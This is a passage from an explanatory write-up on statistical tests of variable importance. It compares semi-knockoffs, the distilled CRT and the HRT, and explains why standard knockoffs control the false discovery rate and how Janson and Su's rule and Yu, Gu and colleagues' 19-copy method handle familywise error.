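This second setting should be a demanding check for false positives, but 50 repetitions give little information about the noisy copy, the one null input that matters. A valid test would reject it two or three times. If the reported type-I error rate is an average over all 49 null inputs, a test that rejected the noisy copy every time and the others 5% of the time would average only about 7%. Reyero Lobo and colleagues do not report the FWER.

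Another experiment used 400 inputs and 300 rows, with the lasso both predicting the outcome and redrawing the inputs, and aimed to control the false discovery rate. The distilled CRT and standard knockoffs made too many false discoveries, but semi-knockoffs and the HRT did not. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, with an added artificial null input that has a correlation of 0.6 with the real ones, semi-knockoffs selected some real measurements with every learner and controlled the error on the artificial input.

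### Why knockoffs usually control the false discovery rate

Standard knockoffs compare each input's importance score with that of an artificial copy. A null input is equally likely to score above or below its copy, independently of the other null inputs. *Familywise Error Rate Control via Knockoffs* (Janson and Su, 2015) describes the result as a one-bit p-value. One bit cannot give strong evidence against an input, so a Bonferroni correction would never reject anything. But many comparisons together give an estimate of how many false claims to expect. If ten inputs score far below their copies, about ten null inputs probably score above theirs by a similar margin. This estimate is enough to control the false discovery rate.

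Knockoffs are also awkward to combine with a trained network. Swapping input $j$ with its copy must flip the sign of that input's score, and swapping any other input with its own copy must leave the score unchanged. A simple comparison of the network's losses does not satisfy the second requirement.

Janson and Su nevertheless derive a rule for family-wise errors in linear regression. The analyst ranks the inputs by the larger score in each pair, goes down the list, and stops at the $v$-th input whose copy scores higher. Every earlier input that scores higher than its copy is declared important. The number of false claims is at most, in distribution, the number of heads before the $v$-th tail in fair coin flips. Even with $v = 1$, the chance of at least one false claim can be 50%. To keep the FWER at 5%, the procedure must use $v = 1$ with probability 10% and otherwise reject nothing, so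 its power cannot exceed 10%. It is much more useful for limiting the chance of several false claims. With $v = 1$, the chance of five or more is at most 1/32, or about 3%.

*Summary Statistics Knockoffs Inference with Family-wise Error Rate Control* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) removes the power limit by making 19 copies of every input. A null input scores higher than all its copies with probability 1/20, so stopping at the first input that scores lower than a copy keeps the FWER at 5%. In the paper's simulations, the observed FWER was close to this target. An earlier method that repeats Janson and Su's procedure many times also controlled the FWER, but its observed rate was far below the target, which reduced its power.

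With 124 inputs, making 19 copies of each adds 2,356 artificial columns. The copies must also resemble the originals more closely than a single copy would, which makes it harder for an active input to score higher than its copies. If one strong active input happens to score below a copy, the search ends, however many others come after it. Yu and colleagues designed the method for genetic studies that publish only correlations between each variant and a disease, and it does not use a trained network.
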